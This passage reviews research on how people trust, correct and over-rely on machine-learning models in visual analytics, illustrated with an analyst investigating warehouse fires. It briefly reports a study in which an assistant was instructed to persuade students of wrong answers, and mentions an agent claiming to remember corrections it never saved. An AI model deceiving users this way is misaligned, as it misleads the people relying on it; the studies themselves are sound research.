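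The failure to find an effect with text isn't clear evidence that the two tasks differ, because the face experiment also didn't show a significant effect on trust once the researchers had separated correction from the promise of learning.

A test of subjectivity would hold everything else constant. Two groups could read the same passages and click on the same number of words. One group would mark place names the program had missed, a task with right answers, and the other would mark the words they found most relevant. If only the first group lost trust, the subjectivity explanation would be much more convincing.

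The systems in these three experiments and in the 2020 study didn't learn anything from the participants. Honeycutt and colleagues did this deliberately, because a system that really learned would have become more accurate for some people than for others. The results therefore concern the act of correcting and the belief that a system is learning. They don't show what happens when an analyst moves the haulage firm's reports together and sees the map respond sensibly. Successful steering might build trust that these experiments couldn't detect. The participants also had to give feedback on every item, whereas an analyst can usually ignore an error that doesn't matter to her.

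### Seeing the reasons without being able to change them

An analyst who sees that a classifier filed a report under arson because of the word "Courier" may want to correct the classifier. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when people see a model's reasons but cannot respond to them.

They ran the experiment twice, with 180 people and a different classifier each time. Participants imagined deciding whether to use a small classifier to sort their boss's emails into hockey and baseball. The first classifier was trained on 16 emails and sorted 76.5% of unseen emails correctly, while the second was trained on 200 and sorted 94.4% correctly.

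Each participant reviewed a classifier's answers for 20 emails, and half of the participants also saw the three words that had most influenced each answer. Participants either gave no feedback, corrected or confirmed the answers, or suggested three important words for each email. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the classifier would use it only after they had finished all 20 emails, so nobody expected it to improve as they worked.

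With the weaker classifier, explanations drew attention to poor reasons as well as wrong answers, and they made people more frustrated and less trusting. Both kinds of feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. People who saw explanations but could not give feedback had the worst experience, but there was no clear sign that it was worse than the separate effects of seeing explanations and lacking feedback added together.

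This seems to contradict the 2020 face experiment, in which people who made corrections trusted the system less. But people who suggested words to the weaker classifier also rated it less accurate than people who gave no feedback did, even though they trusted it more. Both original predictions could therefore be right. Correcting a model may make its errors more noticeable, while the sense of control may make people more willing to accept them.

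Another possible explanation is that people who gave feedback on the emails imagined a better classifier, because they rated their trust after its supposed update without seeing any of its new answers. People correcting the face detector had already seen the results of two supposed updates. Smith-Renner and colleagues didn't separate giving feedback from believing that the classifier would use it, so we can't tell from their experiment which was responsible.

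With the stronger classifier, however, neither explanations nor feedback had a consistent effect on trust. But people who had to suggest words without seeing the classifier's reasons trusted it less than people who had neither explanations nor feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may dislike giving detailed advice if they can't tell why the model needs it. This classifier was wrong on only two of the 20 emails, so participants had little reason to think it needed advice.

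### Seeing improvement that isn't there

Trust also depends on whether people think a model is improving, and they are often wrong. In both text experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, people thought the classifier was more accurate in the last round than in the first, although its accuracy never changed. Even people who gave no feedback and had no reason to think the classifier was learning made this mistake, so correction can't have been the main cause.

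The order of the passages may have contributed to the effect. In the first text experiment, everyone read them in the same order, and later passages could have made the classifier look better by chance. When the researchers varied the order in the second experiment, the effect was only about a quarter as large, though some of the reduction may be due to using students instead of crowdworkers. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually came to accept the system's way of reasoning. In the face experiment, where the system gave no reasons, people thought its accuracy had fallen when it hadn't changed.

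Smith-Renner and colleagues also found false expectations. At the end of the session, they showed participants an email that the weaker classifier had got wrong and asked how it would classify the email now. Among those who had given no feedback, 53% thought it would get the email right. One participant explained that "these programs get better as they function". Only 13% of this group pointed out that the classifier had nothing to learn from.

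People who had given feedback had better grounds for optimism. After the study, the researchers applied each person's feedback to the classifier and measured the result:

| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| Average accuracy with a participant's labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Average accuracy with a participant's suggested words | 86.2% | 95.8% |
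| Improvement that participants expected, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better) | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Feedback helped the weaker classifier far more than the stronger one, as one would expect if corrections fill gaps in the training data, but people expected nearly as much improvement from both. The last row averages everyone's ratings, including those of people who gave no feedback, so it only roughly tests whether people who corrected the model could predict the effect of their corrections. It still suggests that people judge progress more by a general belief about how such programs behave than by how much a particular model can still improve.

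People can think they are performing better just because they believe an AI system is helping them. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes experiments in which people solved word puzzles, some of them falsely believing that an AI system was watching them through a webcam and adjusting the difficulty. In the second experiment, people who believed this rated their performance higher, but their error rate was not significantly different. Warnings may not prevent such effects. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), people who were told to expect a fake AI system to perform poorly still did better and responded faster when they believed it was helping them.

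These findings matter for steering because a program can easily appear to have learned. It can pause with a message about updating, as the researchers' sham systems did, or rearrange a map after every correction. A language-model agent can thank the analyst and say it will remember her correction, even if the program hasn't saved it. None of these experiments used such an agent, so the effect of its assurances on trust is still unknown. Before trusting it more, the analyst could start a new session and give it another report that mentions Norwell Storage, to check whether it still correctly identifies the company's owner.

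## When do analysts rely too much or too little on model output?

An analyst relies on a classifier too much when she accepts its wrong answers, and too little when she rejects its right ones. Suppose a classifier marks 100 news reports as "relevant" or "irrelevant" and gets 80 right. Four analysts check the labels and change any they reject. Because there are only two labels, every change either corrects an error or introduces one.

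| Analyst | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies too much | 80 | 18 | 98 | 82 |
| Relies too little | 50 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| Does both | 62 | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| Relies well | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

The second analyst catches every error but ends up with fewer correct labels than the classifier, because she also rejects 30 of its 80 correct labels.

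Now suppose each analyst rates her trust in the classifier from 0 to 100, and her rating equals the number of labels she accepted. The first two analysts' ratings average 74, close to the classifier's accuracy of 80, although one relies on it far too much and the other far too little. The last two both give a rating of 80, but one finishes with 64 right labels and the other with 100. A trust rating can show roughly how often a person accepts a model's answers, but not which ones she accepts. To find that out, researchers have to count how often she accepts wrong answers and how often she rejects right ones, which many studies don't do.

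### Judging a model by the items it shows

An analyst who labels items for a model also forms an impression of the model from those items. Active learning usually gives her an unrepresentative sample, because it favours items that the model classifies with low confidence. If a classifier is right on 90% of all reports but on only six of the ten she checks, she may conclude that it is right 60% of the time.

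Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020), in *In Automation We Trust*, tested the effect of this choice on 605 crowdworkers. They simulated a classifier that labelled photographs of dogs by breed, and based its confidence in each label on how well people in an earlier study had recognised the breed. Participants checked the labels on 25 training photographs and waited while the classifier supposedly learned. They then accepted or changed its labels on 25 new photographs. Everyone's new photographs included both high-confidence and low-confidence labels, so only the training differed between participants.

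| Training photographs | Labels changed afterwards | Trust at the end, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| All low confidence | 22% | 3.98 |
| Ordered from low to high | 18% | 4.46 |
| Random | 17% | 4.50 |
| Ordered from high to low | 17% | 4.55 |
| All high confidence | 11% | 4.87 |

The selection of photographs mattered much more than their order, and more than how the program showed its uncertainty. During training, each participant saw one of seven displays, including a label alone, a percentage, bar charts and a map of all the photographs. The display made a difference only with particular selections. For example, after training on low-confidence photographs, people changed 20% of the labels if they had seen no confidence display and 25% if they had seen a single bar.

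Iuzzolino and colleagues treat fewer changes as a sign of greater trust and suggest including some high-confidence items to maintain that trust. But they counted changes without checking whether they were correct, and some labels did need changing. The classifier's average confidence across the photographs was about 78%, and the researchers had calibrated it so that its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. If the new photographs were typical, about 22% of their labels were wrong. People who changed only 11% of the labels could have fixed at most half the errors, so the training that produced the most trust may also have produced over-reliance. A random selection of items at least gives analysts a fair sense of the model's accuracy.

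### Does the source of a chart matter?

An analyst might also judge a result by who or what produced it. In *Vis Ex Machina*, Zehrung, Correll and colleagues (2021) asked 114 people to prepare a pitch for a film and choose between two panels of six charts. One panel was labeled "Human-Curated" and the other "Algorithmically-Generated", but the researchers had made all the charts themselves and assigned the labels at random.

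Beforehand, 60% of participants said they preferred recommendations from people, 15% preferred algorithms and 25% had no preference. They then chose the two labels about equally often. Among those who had preferred people, 58% chose the panel with the human label, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance roughly one time in five in a group of that size. Zehrung and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they asked about preferences for songs, so the answers may not reflect people's attitudes to charts.

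Participants mostly explained their choices by what the charts showed, such as budgets or genres. Only 22 of 112 explanations mentioned trust in the source. However, 14% of participants stayed with the source they had preferred even though the other panel seemed to match their interests better. None of the charts was wrong, so the study can't show whether people would accept an algorithm's mistakes. It does suggest that analysts' stated attitudes toward algorithms in general are a poor predictor of which results they will use.

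### When a person reads a chart better than a statistical method

Rejecting a model's answer makes sense if the analyst's judgement is likely to be better. *Trust Your Gut* (Koonchanok, Papka and Reda, 2024) looked for such cases by comparing people with statistical methods given the same data.

In the first experiment, 222 people considered 24 topics each, such as the relationship between time spent on social media and hours of sleep. They stated what they believed, saw a chart of 7, 15 or 30 data points and then revised their answer. The researchers had drawn the points at random from a model whose true relationship they knew. There were also two statistical methods, one that used the data to update the participant's own belief by the rules of probability and one that used only the data.

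| Gap between the correlation in the sample and the expected one | People compared with the method that used their beliefs | People compared with the method that used only data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Method 2.1 times closer to the truth | Method 3.8 times closer |
| 0.2 | About equal | People 3.0 times closer |
| 0.4 | People 1.7 times closer | People 4.0 times closer |

People did better than the methods when the sample was misleading, but worse when it was faithful. Misleading samples were common, with about 41% off by at least 0.2. The first method used the same prior knowledge as the participant but gave more weight to the misleading data than the participant did. People seem to have discounted charts that looked implausible.

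This result depends heavily on how Koonchanok and colleagues defined the truth. They used the average beliefs of 61 crowdworkers, so a "misleading" sample was one that contradicted common opinion, and discounting it was bound to work well. In a real investigation, common opinion can be wrong, and the same scepticism could lead an analyst to dismiss a genuine link between a firm's fires and its owner's insurance claims.

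The paper also describes participants as overconfident. But by its printed formula, the reported score of 33.1 would mean that they expressed too much uncertainty, so it isn't clear whether they were overconfident or underconfident. Because participants never saw the methods' answers, the experiment can suggest when relying on a statistical method would help, but not whether people rely on it at the right times.

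### Learning from outcomes

People can learn how much to rely on a system if they find out when it was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people dot animations. For each one, participants saw an AI system's answer to which colour had more dots, along with its stated confidence, and judged whether the answer was correct. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each of the 50 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been correct.

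The system was right half the time for every group, but the same confidence score corresponded to different accuracy in different groups. In the overconfident version, for example, people should have accepted only answers with a confidence above about 75%.

| Stated confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
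| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high confidence meant probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted when the model's confidence was too high or too low, but many struggled when it was reversed, so that the model was more confident when it was more likely to be wrong. In that group, 44% of people still got no more than 60% of the later trials right, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

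Li and Steyvers model the learning with a simple equation:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes about 1.1. Here b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly she responds to the stated confidence. The average starting values of b and w were 0.60 and 0.69, so people initially expected an answer with 75% confidence to be right about 80% of the time.

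After each trial, the model subtracts this expectation from the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference. If the answer is wrong, the difference is −0.8. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.2, that error would lower the person's expectation at 75% confidence from 80% to about 73%. Without the outcome, the difference can't be calculated, so b and w don't change.

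*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment in which students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4.5, a language model since retired. The researchers had told it which answer to defend and to be as persuasive as possible. In the first four discussions, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others.

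In the third experiment, the fifth discussion covered the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Assistant's record | Students who had learned the outcomes | Students who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

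Students who learned the outcomes relied much less on the assistant with the bad record. Among students who didn't learn them, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. But two-thirds of the students who had learned that their assistant was reliable gave up a correct answer on its advice. Knowing how often it was right didn't help them recognise when it was wrong.

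The second experiment also shows that people can rate one assistant as more trustworthy than another without relying on it more. When students weren't shown outcomes, they rated the assistant with the good record as wrong less often than the one with the bad record, yet they accepted its last answer 90% of the time, compared with 89% for the other. These rates may be unusually high because the assistant, unlike an ordinary analysis tool, was instructed to persuade people of false answers.

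People don't always change their stated confidence in an AI system after learning whether it was right. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the system had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, their estimate didn't change.

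It may be partly reasonable for people to revise their estimate of a system's accuracy more after a failure than after a success. Suppose a person expects the system to be right 80% of the time and gives that belief as much weight as ten observed trials. One more success should raise her estimate only to 9/11, or 82%, and she might not bother to report so small a change. One failure should lower it to 8/11, or 73%, which is harder to ignore. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that the person learned nothing.

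### Why analysts seldom find out

In these experiments, people learned the outcome within seconds. Jones and colleagues note that people usually consult a language model about things they don't already know, and that outcomes may come late, have several possible causes or never become clear. This all applies to open-ended analysis. The analyst investigating the warehouse fires may wait two years for a trial. If the prosecution fails, the reason might be that the model identified the wrong firm or that the police lost a witness. If she asked for a clustering, there may be no single correct answer to compare it with.

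The outcomes an analyst does see can also mislead her. If she reads only the reports that the classifier marks as relevant, she will find the irrelevant ones among them, but not the relevant ones it rejected. She could conclude that it makes few mistakes even if it misses half the reports she needs.

Learning from a mistake is even harder in a long analysis. In their survey of theory, *Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty*, Boley and Sun (2022) contrast single predictions with visual analytics, where the analyst makes a series of choices and each result influences the next. A wrong conclusion could come from the data, the model, the display or the analyst's own reasoning. Following earlier work by Sacha and colleagues, Boley and Sun argue that trust tends to be too high when analysts are unaware of uncertainty and too low when they see uncertainty that isn't there.

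She can create some outcomes herself by reading a random sample of reports, including ones marked as irrelevant, and comparing her labels with the classifier's. With 50 reports and a classifier that is right 80% of the time, her estimate of its accuracy would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That is rough, but precise enough to correct a belief that the classifier is 95% accurate.

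### How well do the remedies work?

Designers often try to improve reliance by displaying uncertainty. *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2024) collected 542 visualization techniques published up to September 2023, 84 of which dealt with awareness of uncertainty. Users had not evaluated about 36% of all 542, so the number of techniques is little evidence of how well they work.

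The dog-breed experiment found no general benefit from uncertainty displays, but participants took the final test without them, so it measured whether the displays had a lasting effect, not whether they help while a person is deciding. The dot experiment suggests that a confidence score can help once people have learned what it means, but can mislead them until then. Biswas and colleagues also cite a study in which confidence displays improved the calibration of trust but didn't guarantee better joint decisions. One reason could be that doubting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one, which is easy with two labels but much harder with twelve.

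The evidence for explanations is weaker than their popularity suggests. The results from the email classifiers and bike-rental forecasts don't show whether explanations helped people spot errors. According to a summary of earlier research in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), explanations can increase trust without reliably improving decisions.

Their own experiment tested whether telling people about a model's limits helps. A representative sample of 418 people in the UK rated a skin-cancer classifier's predictions on 15 cases. One group learned beforehand that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the prediction. This group rated individual predictions somewhat differently from people who had seen no examples, but the effect on calibration was small and depended on the measure. After the researchers accounted for people's existing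 attitudes, the warning had no significant effect on overall trust. Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the correct diagnoses.

Ventura and colleagues also found that calibration depended far more on which set of cases people saw than on what they had been told. They took this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. That doesn't follow, because they measured calibration as the distance between a person's rating and the model's performance, usually on the cases that person saw. If everyone gave a rating of 70%, people whose cases the model got right 60% of the time would be 10 points too high, and people whose cases it got right 80% of the time would be 10 points too low. The set of cases would explain the whole difference even though nobody had noticed how good the predictions were.

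Asking for the analyst's judgement before showing her the model's answer has somewhat better support. Ventura and colleagues cite a study in which this reduced over-reliance and could improve joint performance. Koonchanok and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people made fewer false discoveries when they recorded their expectations before seeing a chart. An analyst who has recorded her own judgement can compare it with the model's answer, but she may still abandon it. The students who talked to the persuasive assistant had all given an answer and rated their confidence in it beforehand. Among those who never learned the outcomes, more than a third still gave up the correct answer they had been surest of.

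## Can a steered model mislead analysts by reflecting their own beliefs?

If an analyst records her judgement before seeing a model's answer, she can use each to check the other, but only if the two are independent. Once she has steered the model, its answer may partly reflect her own judgement.

Suppose the analyst suspects that some of the fires were insurance fraud and others were vandalism. She drags three reports into one group and three into another. The program looks for attributes that distinguish the groups, gives them more weight and redraws the map. The two groups now stand far apart, with other reports gathered around each. The program separated the groups because she asked it to, and it would have done the same for a mistaken grouping if it could find attributes to fit. Yet the new map looks to her like evidence that there were two kinds of fire.

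The analyst then uses the new map to decide what to read and what to group next, so her hunch also shapes the evidence she sees. In the narrative-map study, the students who removed articles from sources they distrusted may have had a similar experience, since every removal left less on the map to contradict them. Even if the program avoids counting the same data twice and calculates everything correctly, the analyst can become too confident because she mistakes what she put into the map for evidence from the data.

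The new map contains some information, because the attributes that fit her grouping are real properties of the reports and some groupings are easier to fit than others. But it is hard to work out how easily the program could have fitted a meaningless grouping.

### Six reports and a hundred coin tosses

Suppose the program records 100 yes/no attributes for each report, such as whether it mentions rain or appeared on a Monday. None of them is related to how the fires started, and each answer is as random as a coin toss.

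For any one attribute, the answers for the six reports can come out in 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways. Two of these match the analyst's split: yes for all three fraud reports and no for all three vandalism reports, or the reverse. The chance of a match is therefore 2/64, or 1 in 32. With 100 attributes:

expected number of matches = 100/32 ≈ 3.1

chance of at least one match = 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

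So the program will almost certainly find an attribute that fits, and usually several. Suppose it finds three, including rain. When all 100 attributes had equal weight, any two reports differed on about half of them, so their squared distance was about 0.5. If the program moves all the weight to the three matching attributes, the squared distance falls to 0 within each group and rises to 1 between the groups. The analyst sees two tight clusters and a short list of reasons for them. She can probably think of an explanation, perhaps that vandals stay home when it rains.

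A significance test on rain alone wouldn't protect her. It would give a 1 in 32 probability of such a match by chance, or p = 0.03, which passes the usual threshold. It wouldn't account for the program having searched 100 attributes before picking rain.

The analyst can use six new reports to test whether the match was an accident. She decides from what she knows of each case whether it was fraud or vandalism, and only then checks whether the report mentions rain. The earlier reports already fixed which label each attribute should indicate, so a random attribute has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six new ones. The chance that any of the three attributes does so is less than 5%. But a genuine clue may be imperfect, so it is better to use more reports and allow some errors. On 20 new reports, a random attribute would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, while a clue that is right in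 80% of cases would do so about 80% of the time.

The order matters because the steered map uses rain to place the new reports. If the analyst sorts them by where they land on the map, rain will appear to pass the test.

Grouping more reports at the start also makes a single accidental match less likely. With ten reports in each group, a random attribute would match the split only about once in 524,000 tries. But a program that can combine many attributes can separate the groups even if no single attribute matches the split perfectly. Lecture slides from CUSO (2015), a doctoral programme run by universities in western Switzerland, illustrate this with real data on 48 wasps in four groups of 12, such as queens and workers. The projection used 40 randomly selected oligos, short strands of DNA used to measure gene activity, and showed the view that best separated the groups. That separation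 may not be real, because with 40 measurements and only 48 wasps, a method that looks for the best separation can make even randomly assigned groups look distinct.

### How often do people report patterns that aren't there?

People find accidental patterns even without a model's help. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested how often this happens when people explore charts freely. They gave 28 students up to 15 minutes with data about either shoppers or sleep, and asked them to write down "any reliable observations". The students could make, filter and compare bar charts and heat maps, but they could not steer a model, so the experiment doesn't show how steering affects people's judgement of patterns.

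The researchers could mark each observation as true or false because they had generated the data. They paired the attributes at random and built a correlation of random strength into each pair, leaving all other attributes unrelated. If a student wrote that age and spending were linked, the researchers checked whether they had built in that link. This settled about 70% of the observations. To check the rest, such as a claim about the average age in one region, they generated 100 million records from the same model and tested the claims on those.

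Zgraggen's thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), reports that the average student was right in 37.5% of their observations. Across the whole group, 92 of the 155 observations were wrong. In 91 of those, a student reported a pattern that didn't exist, and in the other, a student denied a pattern that did.

The error rate depends heavily on the data. The shopping data had 12 attributes, and only six of the 66 possible pairs had a real correlation. Someone who picked a pair at random and said it was correlated would have been wrong about nine times in ten. Real data often contain more relationships. Sarma and colleagues cite another study in which people worked on specific tasks and about 20% of their answers were wrong.

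Zgraggen and colleagues then turned the students' observations into statistical tests. The table shows the average share of positive findings that were false.

| Who or what judged the pattern | False findings |
|---|---|
| The students | 74% |
| A test on the data they had explored | 11% |
| A test on new data | 4.6% |
| A test on the explored data that also counted unreported comparisons | 6.2% |

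Most of the false patterns failed a test even on the data the students had explored. The students had mainly mistaken weak patterns for strong ones, which anyone can do on a first look at a chart. The feedback loop between belief and display is more relevant to the drop from 11% to 4.6%, which concerns patterns that passed a test on the explored data but failed on new data. With only 28 students, that drop could easily be chance, although statistical theory predicts one. Steering should produce more patterns that pass the first test and fail the second, because the program is designed to select the attributes that fit best.

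Counting unreported comparisons took a lot of work. The researchers went through video and eye-tracking recordings with each student and identified 620 comparisons that had led to no written observation, about 22 per person. A steering program could do some of this counting automatically by recording how many attributes it searches. In the six-report example, it could show the analyst that a random split would have had a matching attribute 96% of the time.

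Some evidence suggests that telling people about such risks helps. In *Odds and insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) found that some ways of displaying uncertainty led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction for multiple comparisons. The participants were again judging data, not a model they had changed.

### Measuring where an analyst has been looking

Another approach is to warn the analyst when her attention becomes lopsided. A program can log every item she hovers over, opens or selects, and compare the log with what would be expected if she were equally likely to choose any item. *Left, Right, and Gender* (Wall, Narechania and colleagues, 2021) used two such measures, both running from 0 (no bias) to 1 (high bias). One measures how unevenly she spreads her actions over the items. The other measures how much the items she has used differ from the whole collection on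 each attribute.

The following formula isn't theirs, but it expresses the second idea simply:

bias = ½ × Σ |share of actions in category k − share of items in category k|

Suppose 40 of the analyst's 400 reports mention the haulage firm, and she directs 80% of her actions at those 40. The differences are 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for reports that mention the firm and 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 for the others, so the bias is 0.7.

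That number doesn't show that she is making a mistake. Wall and colleagues stress that they use "bias" in a neutral sense and that the user has to interpret it in light of her goals. An analyst who has good reason to suspect the firm should read more about it. Someone trying to refute a hunch would also open the same reports as someone trying to confirm it, so the log can't be used to tell them apart.

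Related attributes cause further confusion. Wall and colleagues created 180 fictitious politicians based on the legislature of the US state of Georgia. About 32% of them were women, but the share was 57% among Democrats and 14% among Republicans. Someone who looked equally at every Democrat and at no Republicans would score 0.59 for party on the formula above, and 0.25 for gender even if she had never considered gender.

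Steering makes the log even harder to interpret. If the program has filled the screen with reports about the firm, the analyst will open many of them whatever she believes, and the score will partly measure the program's choices. It might be fairer to compare her actions with the reports the program showed her. *Lumos* (2021), which Wall and colleagues adapted for their software, lets the user choose the distribution her behaviour is compared with. But a baseline taken from a steered display would hide any bias she had already passed on to the model, so the program would need to keep the original comparison as well.

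### Does it help to show people their own traces?

After three smaller laboratory studies, Wall and colleagues tested this in an online experiment. Participants chose ten of the politicians for a committee to review public opinion on a law banning abortion after six weeks. In a second task, they chose ten films to represent a collection of 180. All participants used a scatterplot with filters, and no model learned from what they did.

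Some participants saw their traces while they worked. Points turned a darker blue the more often a participant had used them, and a side panel compared the participant's attention with the data for each attribute. Others saw a summary only after making their choices, some saw both the traces and the summary, and a control group saw neither.

Wall and colleagues call their results inconclusive on the main question, whether traces make decisions less biased. They found some evidence that traces, particularly the summaries, can change people's behaviour or make them more aware of possible unconscious biases, but final decisions did not change substantially. Greater awareness may even have strengthened biases that people held deliberately. For instance, a participant who wanted more women on the committee could use the panel to check that she was favouring them enough.

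*Competing Models* (2020), a paper on inferring users' interests from their actions, notes that showing people their bias may lead them to explore more widely or may simply confirm their interest in one part of the data. If a panel shows an analyst with a hunch about the haulage firm that she has concentrated on it, she might take this as a warning or as a sign of progress.

### When a belief belongs in the model

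Analysts still have good reason to include their beliefs in models. Much of what an expert knows, such as who owns Norwell Storage, isn't in the data, and a model without that knowledge has less information.

A steered model can also make an analyst's vague hunch easier to test. "The firm has something to do with it" is hard to test, but a map that gives most of its weight to the firm's name and to insurance claims is specific enough for the analyst to derive predictions. For example, new reports about the firm's fires should mention recent insurance claims more often than reports about other fires do. If they don't, she has learned something she might never have learned from the hunch alone.

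An experiment on scatterplots gives this view some support. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people about 16 relationships, such as how a film's length relates to its ticket sales. Half of the participants first drew the trend they expected and rated how sure they were of it. Everyone then saw a sample of the data and described what they thought the true relationship was.

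| | Drew their belief first | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusions | 54% | 44.5% |
| Reported relationships that were false | 47.2% | 53.5% |

Drawing their beliefs first helped people, but nearly half the relationships they reported were still false. The test also favoured prior beliefs, because the researchers had based the true relationships on other people's average answers, as they did in their later comparison of people with statistical methods.

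People also seemed to hold on to their beliefs too firmly. Those who had drawn a trend first were less likely to trust the larger samples, which were the reliable ones. One wrote that a large sample that contradicted their belief "is wrong in some sense". Each person saw only two large samples, so this evidence is limited. In a second experiment, with 120 people, Koonchanok and colleagues tried highlighting the points that contradicted a person's belief and, separately, showing the uncertainty in the sample. Neither made people significantly more accurate than drawing the belief alone.

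The participants' drawings did not change the data they saw next, which is the important difference from steering. Participants compared a belief with an independent sample. A steered map combines belief and data in one picture, so the analyst needs some way to separate them.

### Separating the belief from the evidence

The most direct way is to hold back some of the data. The analyst could steer the map with 300 of her 400 reports, write down what her grouping predicts, and then check the other 100. This works like a test set, except that it tests her interpretation instead of the model's accuracy. Zgraggen points out that splitting a dataset makes real patterns harder to detect, because each part has fewer items. The held-back reports can also be used for only one such check.

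When there are too few reports to hold any back, the program could shuffle the reports among the analyst's groups at random, steer a map with each shuffled grouping and show her how cleanly the groups separate. There are ten ways to split six reports into two groups of three. With 100 random attributes, on average 9.6 of the ten splits would have at least one matching attribute, so she would see that nearly any grouping produces a map as convincing as hers. With only six reports, even a correct grouping could do no better than rank first out of ten, which is weak support. With ten reports in each group, there are 92,378 possible splits, so ranking first would be much stronger evidence.

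Koonchanok and colleagues describe a similar method, called a lineup, in which statisticians hide the plot of the real data among decoys generated by chance and ask someone who hasn't seen it to pick the odd one out. With 19 decoys, a person who is guessing will be right one time in 20. For a steered map, a colleague would have to do the picking, because the analyst would recognise her own arrangement. The decoys also have to be realistic. If they lack some obvious feature of real news reports, such as several papers printing the same agency story, the colleague may spot the real map for a reason unrelated to the analyst's hunch.

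Random layouts show whether a grouping is better than chance, but an analyst usually wants to know whether her explanation is better than another one. She could steer a second map as if a gang had set the fires, giving weight to the method and the time of night, and compare how well each map predicts the held-back reports. If both do equally well, the neat clusters on her first map give her no reason to suspect the firm rather than a gang.

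These checks are easier if the program records what came from the user. Zgraggen built something close to this, a "risk gauge" at the side of the screen that lists every hypothesis the user has explored, with the test result and a running allowance for false discoveries. The program also adds some hypotheses itself by guessing which comparisons the user is making, and he acknowledges that the guesses could often be wrong. For steering, the list would have to include the analyst's groupings, links and changes to weights. A map could draw the analyst's links in a different colour so that she would not mistake one for a discovery after a long session.

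Colouring her links wouldn't be enough, because her actions also move reports she never touched. The program could show the effect of each change by removing them one at a time and recalculating the map. Suppose she has entered that the firm owns Norwell Storage, and the map shows both companies at the centre of a single group of fires. If the group remains when her statement is removed, the reports contain other evidence that connects the companies. If the group splits, the connection depends on her statement. She may still be right, but she will have to confirm the ownership in a company register, because the map only reflects what she entered.
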